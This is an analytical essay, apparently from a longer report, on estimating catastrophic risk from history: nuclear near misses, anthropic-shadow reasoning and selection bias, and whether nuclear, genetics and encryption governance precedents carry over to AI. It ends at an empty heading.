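Someone who initially thought 1% and 20% were equally likely should now be about 85% confident in the lower figure. Their estimate of the risk in the next decade falls from 10.5% to about 4%. More than three quarters of that 4% comes from the remaining chance, roughly 15%, that the true figure is 20% and the world has been lucky.

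The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years, so the calculation gives an average, which could be a poor guide to the future. There are more nuclear states now than in 1962, and Chatham House (2022), a London think tank, warned that the growing complexity of nuclear policy is changing the risk of escalation through misunderstanding.

### How close the world came

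Near misses provide information that a simple count of wars leaves out. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), another Chatham House study, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons. Four took place in October and November 1962.

Two of the cases were American false alarms. On 9 November 1979, the computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, reported a Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Staff checked a separate radar network, which showed no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused the other false alarm. At 2:26 a.m., Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call saying that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski was due to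 tell the president, a third call reported that no other warning system had detected them.

The best-known Soviet case came on the night of 25 September 1983, when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors at once, because they would have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and noticed that the system wasn't detecting any missile trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out if he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had probably picked up reflected sunlight.

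These cases may show that the safeguards worked. Independent sensors, which were there to catch false alarms, did not confirm either American alarm, and NORAD tightened its rules on evidence in 1980. Lewis and colleagues accept that if Petrov had passed on the warning, someone above him might also have judged it false.

Lewis and colleagues prefer the other reading, that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented disaster several times by disobeying protocol. Petrov was covering another officer's shift that night and had a scientific background that ordinary operators lacked. NORAD had its second false alarm only seven months after the first.

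The two readings overlap, because armed forces put people in the chain of command partly so that someone can question a machine. Whether Petrov's decision was luck depends on how many other officers would have made it, which realistic, unannounced drills would help to estimate. Investigators can also ask how many barriers remained when the alarm ended. If three independent barriers remained and each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of war was 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 if only one remained. It also matters whether the barriers could all fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a shared computer, and whether the same fault came back after officials said they had fixed it.

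Better answers to these questions would improve the estimate of risk considerably. Thirteen near misses in eight decades is about 1.6 a decade. If each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the risk from near misses alone would be about 1.6% a decade, and if each had a 10% chance, about 16%. The probability of getting through all 13 without nuclear war would be 88% in the first case and 25% in the second. If the chance had been 30% each time, that probability would be only 1%, so it's hard to believe that the incidents were typically that dangerous.

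The 2014 study's count of 13 is uncertain. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) counted 12 in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*. The 2014 study left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, on the grounds that leaders there were escalating deliberately rather than by mistake. It also left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as the one in January 1961, when an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. Dan Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara as later saying that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" averted an explosion.

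Secrecy probably hides other incidents. Lewis and colleagues found no reported near misses in China, but took this as a sign of how little outsiders know. Conn (2016) also describes *Accidental Nuclear War*, a timeline of close calls, as very incomplete because it relies on declassified American documents.

A forum post, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, uses the hidden incidents to argue that nuclear war was very likely and that we live in an improbable world where it didn't happen. The post starts from a rule of thumb that other fields have about 100 close calls for every disaster. With 13 near misses, that rule gives an 88% chance of avoiding war, so the outcome we got was likely. The post's conclusion would follow only if there had been hundreds of near misses; with 300, the chance of avoiding war would be about 5%. But if historians did discover 300, it would be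 more reasonable to conclude that most of them were less dangerous than they looked, because the discoveries would show not only that alarms were more common than people thought but also that the world had survived more of them.

### Why people count near misses as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to judge a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the mission escaped ruin from a flaw only because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. In a third, the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but people rated the manager much the same after the lucky escape as after the successful mission.

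In another exercise, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable sandstorm. In a 2011 article for Harvard Business Review, the researchers reported that three quarters of the people who knew the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those who didn't know this. The instructions gave everyone the same probability of damage, so the earlier storms should have made no difference.

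It is sometimes reasonable to find a near miss reassuring. When nobody knows the odds, each alarm that ends safely is slight evidence that such alarms usually end safely. But it is a mistake to give a near miss as much credit as a year in which nothing went wrong.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The same incident can make one official complacent and another cautious. Tinsley later wrote that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, sometimes because of bad leadership but also because of basic psychology.

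One way to correct for this is to score each incident by how likely it was to end in disaster instead of whether it did. If each of the 13 nuclear incidents had a 5% chance of leading to war, the expected number of wars is 13 × 0.05, or 0.65, so an analyst would record 0.65 failures instead of zero. The 5% is a guess, but people who treat every near miss as a success are implicitly guessing 0%.

### Disasters that would have left no observers

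Some researchers think survival is even less reassuring than this, because nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record therefore systematically understates the risk from events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. "Anthropic" here refers to the effect of our own existence on what we can observe.

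Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives the formula. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and *Q* the chance that humanity would survive it. People can be alive afterwards in two ways. Either there was no catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − *P*, or there was one and they survived, which has a probability of *PQ*. If people are alive, the probability that a catastrophe happened is

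*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11. The real risk was 1 in 2, so survivors who took 1 in 11 as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. (The nuclear calculation gave the same number by coincidence.) The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković concludes that the past is no guide to disasters that nobody could survive.

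Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out important evidence, namely that people survived for so long. For example, suppose people look back over 11 periods and find traces of one eruption. They know that each eruption had a 10% chance of leaving survivors, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

- The probability of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.39 if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, and about 0.0014 if it is 1 in 2. Survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1.
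- Given survival, the probability of finding exactly one eruption is about 0.10 if the chance is 1 in 11, and about 0.39 if it is 1 in 2. This favours the higher chance by about 3.9 to 1.
- Dividing 280 by 3.9 gives about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance.

Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would also be 72 to 1 evidence that the chance of heads was 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 2, so the danger of extinction makes no difference to the strength of the evidence. The argument for an anthropic shadow includes the 3.9 but leaves out the 280, which Thomas compares to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

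Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and whose existence never depended on it. The Martian can treat the record of eruptions as ordinary evidence. A person on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion, even though they could not have been around to observe a fatal eruption.

This reply depends on a disputed premise, that people should match their expectations to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas defends it, but philosophers disagree about it in other puzzles. Thomas's case seems stronger, because without a premise like this, even ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on how many people a toss might bring into existence. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejected the anthropic shadow effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

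The original argument is partly right. The formula correctly describes what people should expect to find in their past if they already know the risk. A record of zero disasters also probably understates the risk, since a risk can't be below zero, but a record of zero heads probably understates a coin's chance of landing heads for the same reason.

The choice of method can matter less than the dispute suggests. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the rate of cosmic events that would destroy the Earth, using the dates when planets formed to avoid the supposed bias. According to Thomas, they found with 95% confidence that such events happen at most once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's ordinary calculation gives once every 4.5 billion years.

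The debate over the anthropic shadow concerns only disasters that would have left no observers. A nuclear war would almost certainly have left some, and the financial crisis and leaded petrol did. The anthropic shadow is therefore no reason to discount the usual examples of good governance. Ordinary luck is still a reason to discount them, because eight decades without a nuclear war would have had a 17% chance even at the higher level of risk.

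### Cases that drop out of the record

A more ordinary kind of selection affects almost every list of past cases. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is hardly evidence for the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be good evidence. Someone who looks for technologies that are safe today and notices that they all have regulators makes the same mistake.

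For this reason, lists of famous successes overstate how often institutions succeed. The best protection is still to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. If the rule produces too many cases to study, a random sample is better than the best-known ones.

Secrecy also makes the record look too good. Before Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme, an analyst could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because Moscow still officially denied the programme. One check is to compare open countries with closed ones. If nearly all the known failures come from countries that publish their records, the closed countries are probably hiding some.

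Other kinds of selection make institutions look worse than they are. A disaster leads to inquiries, lawsuits and books, while a routine decision that prevented one may be recorded only in an agency's files. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) similarly notes that near misses tend to be known only locally, while the response to a disaster is highly public. Successful prevention can also make the original warning look like a false alarm, as happened with the year-2000 computer repairs.

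Comparing countries can reveal some of the harm that governance prevented. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug went on sale in dozens of other countries and caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more babies. People remember Kelsey's decision because the harm in those countries showed what it had prevented. If every country had refused the drug, people would probably have forgotten the application. Analysts can look for similar cases in regulators' files of rejected products, though some of those products would have been harmless.

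Technologies that people abandoned early are also easy to miss. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed digging a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions, then shelved the plan in 1962 after local Iñupiat people and several scientists objected. A list of technologies in use today would omit this possible governance success, and omitting such cases makes the estimated success rate too low. But plenty of dangerous ideas fail because they cost too much or don't work, and those don't count as governance successes. Old budgets, patents and planning documents can help show which ideas people dropped and why.

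Leaving out unfinished cases can make governance look faster than it is. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) finds a version of this problem in forecasting data from Metaculus. If researchers score only the events that have already happened, they leave out the ones that are taking longer, so events seem to arrive surprisingly early. The same can happen with regulation. Suppose scientists warned about ten products 30 years ago, and governments restricted five of them after 10 years but still haven't restricted the other five. The average delay is 10 years if we count only the finished cases, but at least 20 years if we count all ten. A simple remedy is to count how many products governments restricted within, say, 15 years of the warning, and to include only warnings that are at least 15 years old.

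Some of these distortions raise the apparent success rate and others lower it, and there's no reason to assume that they cancel out. Analysts can work out how large a distortion would have to be to change their conclusion. In the invented record of twenty cases, institutions avoided the harm in eight and failed to avoid it in twelve, a success rate of 40%. For the true rate to be 60%, failures would have to be 2.25 times as likely as successes to get into the record, because correcting for that turns the 8 successes into 18, and 18 out of 30 is 60%. A difference that large is plausible if the cases come from official inquiries, but much less so if they come from a complete list of warnings.

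## Testing whether a past case carries over to AI

Even a perfect estimate of how often institutions succeeded in the past, corrected for luck and missing cases, would help predict what happens with AI only if the causes of those successes are present for AI too. People usually debate this by listing similarities and differences. For example, nuclear technology and AI both grew out of scientific breakthroughs and have civilian and military uses, but governments built the bomb, while private companies are building AI. Either side can keep adding to such a list, so a useful comparison has to identify which items affect whether governance succeeds.

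### Which similarities count

An argument from analogy starts with two things known to be alike in some ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might be inhabited, because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill later held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes such a conclusion a little more probable.

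The strength of an analogy depends on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, not just on how many there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this with an example. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length are too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

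In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for an argument by analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the one we want to predict, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. These requirements are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin used twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory sparks to predict that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though nobody knew of a causal link between those properties and the attraction.

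Paul Bartha's 2010 version of the test has two conditions. The known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the result, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. Only features that play a part in that connection count, so most of the similarities and differences usually listed are irrelevant.

A difference between two cases can also strengthen a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but that makes ancient Mars a better candidate for life, because cold makes life harder. Some differences between AI and earlier technologies may make AI easier to govern. For example, training the most advanced AI takes an enormous data centre, while a laboratory can edit genes in an ordinary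 room.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish only the first. One of Cartwright's examples is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that gave children extra food and taught their mothers how to feed them better. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the drop to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the programme. Six years later, carers in the areas it covered had learned more about feeding children, but malnutrition was as common there as elsewhere.

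Bangladeshi families often gave a child the programme's food in place of the usual meal and gave that meal to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law was in charge of the other women. The lessons could help only if they reached the person who controlled what the child ate. In Cartwright's analysis, the same general principle probably held in both countries, but in Bangladesh the mothers who were taught often weren't in charge of the child's food. A policy also needs what Cartwright calls supporting factors, without which it can't work. Lessons about nutrition don't help a mother who has no food to give, so both programmes supplied some. An AI regulator copied from aviation could have the same powers over companies but lack a supporting factor, such as investigators able to work out why a system had gone wrong.

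A policy can still work without a condition it relied on elsewhere, because something else may serve the same purpose. In Bangladesh, for example, teaching fathers and grandmothers might have worked. Cartwright warns that people both adopt policies that won't work for them and reject ones that would.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a mathematical treatment of the problem. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If three quarters of people in Los Angeles are young, it cures 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, of patients there. If only a quarter of New Yorkers are young, the figure for New York is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. The general formula is

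*P\**(cure if treated) = Σ *P*(cure if treated, given age) × *P\**(age),

where the asterisk marks New York and the sum runs over the age groups.

The formula is valid only if the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a diagram of the causes at work and mark each one that might operate differently in the new place. If every cause has a mark, nothing learned in Los Angeles applies to New York.

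Some visible differences need no correction. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers scored differently only because they learn languages younger. If ages are the same in both cities and language has no effect on the cure, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. The result would need correcting if the scores differed because New Yorkers were older. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is true, so they need to know why the cities differ.

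Pearl and Bareinboim also note that researchers who list reasons why a result may not carry over look prudent, while those who state the assumptions under which it would carry over invite criticism. Researchers therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Similarly, in arguments about AI, critics of a precedent list differences, and people who cite the ozone treaty rarely say what would have to be true of AI for the comparison to hold.

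### The test

These ideas reduce to one test with three steps:

1. Name the mechanism that produced the past result.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Check whether each condition, or something that could replace it, holds for AI.

The history of genetics shows why the test is better than looking for resemblance. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares the 1970s pause on recombinant DNA research with later attempts to stop scientists from making heritable edits to human embryos. Scientists called for a pause on embryo editing in 2015. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work and had not prevented it. A court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. Scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium, but many leading researchers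 opposed it.

The two cases involve the same profession and closely related technologies, so counting similarities would have wrongly predicted that the earlier success would carry over. The 1970s success worked through voluntary agreement among a small group on a narrow question of safety. By the 2010s, more people had a stake, commercial interests were larger, and much of the dispute was about ethics, on which agreement is harder to reach.

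### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and blocked the plan. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

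*You need to know about the Baruch Plan* compares the plan to a pause in AI development and attributes the plan's rejection to Soviet fear of losing the chance to get the bomb. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University discusses other explanations in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics.

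The lesson for AI depends on which cause mattered most. If the plan failed because it would have preserved an American lead, a similar plan for AI would probably fail while one country was clearly ahead, but might succeed between equals. If Stalin would never have let foreign inspectors into Soviet plants, fairer terms would have made no difference, and AI negotiators should worry more about whether rivals will accept inspection. Both obstacles existed in 1946, so we can't tell from this one failure which was decisive.

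### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to work towards disarmament. Other members agreed never to acquire such weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members don't divert civilian material to bombs.

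People who call the treaty a success often start with President Kennedy's 1963 warning that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Nine have them today. Vermeer notes that ten countries have built them and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

The gap between 25 and nine exaggerates how much proliferation anyone prevented, because Kennedy was describing a possibility while seeking support for a ban on nuclear tests. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight more countries that he thought might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did (China, India, Israel and South Africa), as did two that were not on the list, Pakistan and North Korea.

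The treaty was also weak at first. Bunk's excerpt from *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that it lacked effective verification and that France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Membership later grew to more than 190 countries. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because North Korea probably separated some plutonium while still a member, and Iraq ran a secret bomb programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

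It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with varied results and asks whether statistics can answer the question. As with human rights treaties, governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in the bomb lose little by joining. Suppose 90 countries each have a 1% chance of building a bomb and 10 others each have a 50% chance. If the 90 join and the 10 stay out, each member will be one-fiftieth as likely to build a bomb as each non-member, even if the treaty has no effect.

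In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to join treaties in general. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the treaty had some effect, but a country's willingness to sign treaties is only a rough guide to how much it wants a bomb.

The superpowers also helped limit the spread of the bomb, through what Asterisk describes as a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for nuclear weapons, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. The most plausible mechanism therefore combines pressure on allies from two rivals that wanted few other nuclear states, the treaty that gave them a common rule to enforce, and inspectors who kept track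 of the material.

This did much less to restrain the superpowers themselves, which matters because many of the worst fears about AI concern what the leading developers might build. The world's stockpile grew from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for limiting the leaders. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

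### Checking the conditions for AI

The nuclear mechanism relied on five main conditions:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce material | Strong | Partly met by chips |
| Detectability | Good for declared sites, poor for secret ones | Good for large data centres, poor for what they are doing |
| Few actors | Mostly governments | Few can train the best systems, but many can use them |
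| Shared view of the danger | Developed over two decades | Weak in 2025 |
| Mutual vulnerability | Clear by the 1960s | Uncertain |

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons makers typically raise this to about 90%, which takes a specialised plant. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz's review covers, argue that governments can control chips better than data or algorithms because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain.

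However, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while the amount of computing needed for a given AI ability falls as programmers find better methods. If the computing needed halved every year, a system that took 32,000 chips to train would take only 1,000 five years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

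Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material, since they aren't radioactive. A huge data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but its electricity use doesn't show outsiders whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but there is no equally simple measurement for AI.

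The line between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was never as clear as people now suppose. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that governments had to negotiate it. AI has few agreed thresholds today, but that doesn't show that agreement is impossible. Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early enough.

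The comparison with fissile material fails most clearly after a company has trained a model. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can easily copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. People still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the company needed to train it. Chip controls can therefore limit who creates the most advanced systems, but they do much less to limit who uses a system once its weights have leaked or its maker has published them.

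The number of actors also depends on whether an agreement covers training or the use of published models. An agreement on training would have to cover a few companies and the governments that oversee them, a smaller group than the NPT's membership, while one on use would have to cover millions of people. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, so states would have to regulate their own industries before they could keep promises to each other.

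In 2025 the United States and China did not appear to share a view of the danger. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, recounts Vice President Vance telling a Paris summit in February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. Three months later the Commerce Department cancelled the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule. In July China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance. Whether countries share a view of the danger can change faster than the other conditions, and the absence of a shared view early on isn't unusual. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA.

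Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power would deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure. But a government would have to recognise in time that a rival's project was about to give it a decisive lead, which is harder than noticing a missile attack. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sees the long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives as a major source of miscalculation. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, though it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. If Fearon is right, the leading powers would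 still be unable to dominate each other completely and would share an interest in keeping dangerous systems from everyone else.

On this evidence, the NPT gives little reason to expect governments to limit the leading AI developers. It gives somewhat more reason to think that the United States and China could cooperate to keep the most dangerous systems from others, provided they came to see this as a common interest. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the NPT as a model altogether, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Their argument is persuasive for AI in medicine or hiring, but rules for each sector would not cover a system that was dangerous before anyone put it to use.

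The conditions that helped nuclear governance succeed can also weaken, so its success can't be treated as permanent. The Quincy Institute argued in January 2026 that cooperation against proliferation, on which that success depends, had fallen apart in recent years, although it remained in the interest of all three major nuclear powers.

### Uses of nuclear history that need less similarity

Hatz concludes that many researchers use the nuclear comparison in ways that don't depend on close similarity. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe AI competition more precisely. Stafford and colleagues combine ideas from arms races and patent races, and find that investing in safety can increase total risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so Toby Ord warns AI developers who hope secrecy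 will keep rivals far behind not to leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system.

This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to use it to predict success. A concept can be useful even if the outcome it once described never recurs. But a warning needs some similarity between the cases, so Ord's warning is relevant only if AI secrets leak about as easily as nuclear secrets did, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

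Metaphors can also bring in unchecked assumptions. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a weapon. It points out that proposing a body like the IAEA or the particle physics laboratory CERN can shape people's views on which AI problems need global governance and whether a new organisation is feasible. It also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tough policing than those who read about it as a "virus".

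### RAND's four models

Vermeer avoids choosing a single precedent by attaching conditions to four of them:

| Precedent | Kind of AI that would suit it |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear technology | Seriously dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor |
| The internet | Low risk, with developers who can agree on common standards |
| Genetic engineering | Dangerous but cheap to develop |
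| Encryption | Also dangerous but cheap to develop, though mainly as a warning against aggressive controls |

The internet grew out of a culture of openly sharing ideas. The American government paid for early research and then deliberately handed control to private organisations. Safety was not an obvious concern at the time, so the internet's success is weak evidence of whether the same approach would work for a technology that might be catastrophic. Encryption policy's early success rested instead on an agreement about when the National Security Agency could review academics' research, which came out of talks the agency began with them in 1979. The controls failed after that consensus broke down and encryption products had spread.

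A single AI model can belong in more than one row. It may fit the nuclear governance model while a company is training it in a giant data centre, and the genetic one after the company publishes the weights. But the genetic model relied on researchers agreeing about the risks, and Vermeer says AI researchers have no such agreement. He notes that even many of the people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it.

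### MIRI's six criteria

MIRI took a different approach in 2013. It proposed that a past case could help predict how policymakers will handle AGI if it largely shared six features:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
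5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit all humanity.

Smallpox met few of these. The disease had existed for millennia, and several countries had already eliminated it before the worldwide campaign. Rich countries also stood to save money by helping, since the United States alone was spending about $100 million a year on routine vaccination in 1968. MIRI concluded that the eradication of smallpox was not especially relevant to AI. Eradication also succeeded for reasons that have no equivalent in AI. Smallpox had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to find, and a cheap vaccine gave lasting protection.

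MIRI thought climate change offered limited insight, mainly because its harms fall disproportionately on poor people in poor countries and it gives policymakers much less personal incentive to act than AI does. A failure on climate would be only weak evidence that they will fail on AI. MIRI found the 2008 financial crisis more worrying because it hurt many powerful people, yet they didn't prevent it, partly because they were overconfident, neglected unlikely disasters and assumed the problem was somebody else's job. MIRI called this a "small but significant challenge" to optimism about AI.

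Personal incentives clearly aren't enough to ensure good decisions. Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis had every reason to avoid a nuclear war, but Jonah Sinick, researching the crisis for MIRI, found that they still made many poor decisions. He argued that if the chance of full-scale war was even 1%, their conduct would be evidence against elites handling AI well.

Five of the six criteria describe how hard or important a problem is, and only the one about incentives gives a reason institutions might succeed. The criteria are useful for finding cases as difficult as AI, but a case could meet all six and still have succeeded for a reason that has no counterpart in AI.

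### When a failure carries over and a success does not

A success usually needs several conditions at once, and the absence of just one may be enough to cause failure. Suppose a past success depended on five conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of holding for AI. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Suppose also that a past failure had a single cause, which has an 80% chance of being present for AI. Unless something counteracts that cause, the failure has about an 80% chance of recurring.

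This gives pessimists an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because institutions can succeed in more than one way. If three mechanisms each had an independent 33% chance of working, the probability that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. In practice the chances are probably linked. Distrust between two governments, for example, could block a treaty, joint safety research and shared inspections all at once.

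The regulatory failure over leaded petrol could easily be repeated with AI. Regulators relied on research that the industry paid for, and AI regulators would have the same problem, despite the differences between the technologies, if companies controlled most of the evidence about their own systems. Aviation's success carries over less completely. Investigators made flying safer by studying one crash after another, which could also work for AI accidents that are visible and limited, but not for a disaster that left no chance to try again.

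Encryption controls failed because people could copy the product and get it from abroad. The same is true of published model weights, so the failure is strong evidence against relying on export rules to contain them. It is much weaker evidence against controls on advanced chips, which people can't copy by downloading a file.

People can also remove the cause of a past failure once they understand it. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked inspectors, and governments corrected this when they wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention. A failure with a known and affordable remedy should therefore count less against AI governance than one that occurred because powerful people profited from the danger.

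## Judging the claim that AI is too different for history to help

Some people think that comparing AI with past cases one condition at a time is wasted effort, because AI breaks every precedent for the same few reasons. Their argument runs:

1. Institutions handled past dangers because certain conditions held.
2. Transformative AI removes those conditions.
3. So past successes tell us little about how institutions will handle transformative AI.

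Attributing past governance successes to specific conditions is more useful than complaining that AI has no reference class, because people can check the proposed causes. Supporters usually have four conditions in mind: institutions had time to respond, they could learn from their errors, and the technology neither acted against the people governing it nor changed the governing institutions.

The second premise can be partly true. AI might shorten the time available without eliminating it, or rule out learning from one kind of accident but not from others. Past successes also depended on different conditions from one another. The ozone treaty worked because governments could strengthen a weak first target, while the year-2000 repairs had to work by a fixed date. A technology that allowed no second attempt would therefore weaken the ozone precedent more than the year-2000 one.

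### The case for continuity

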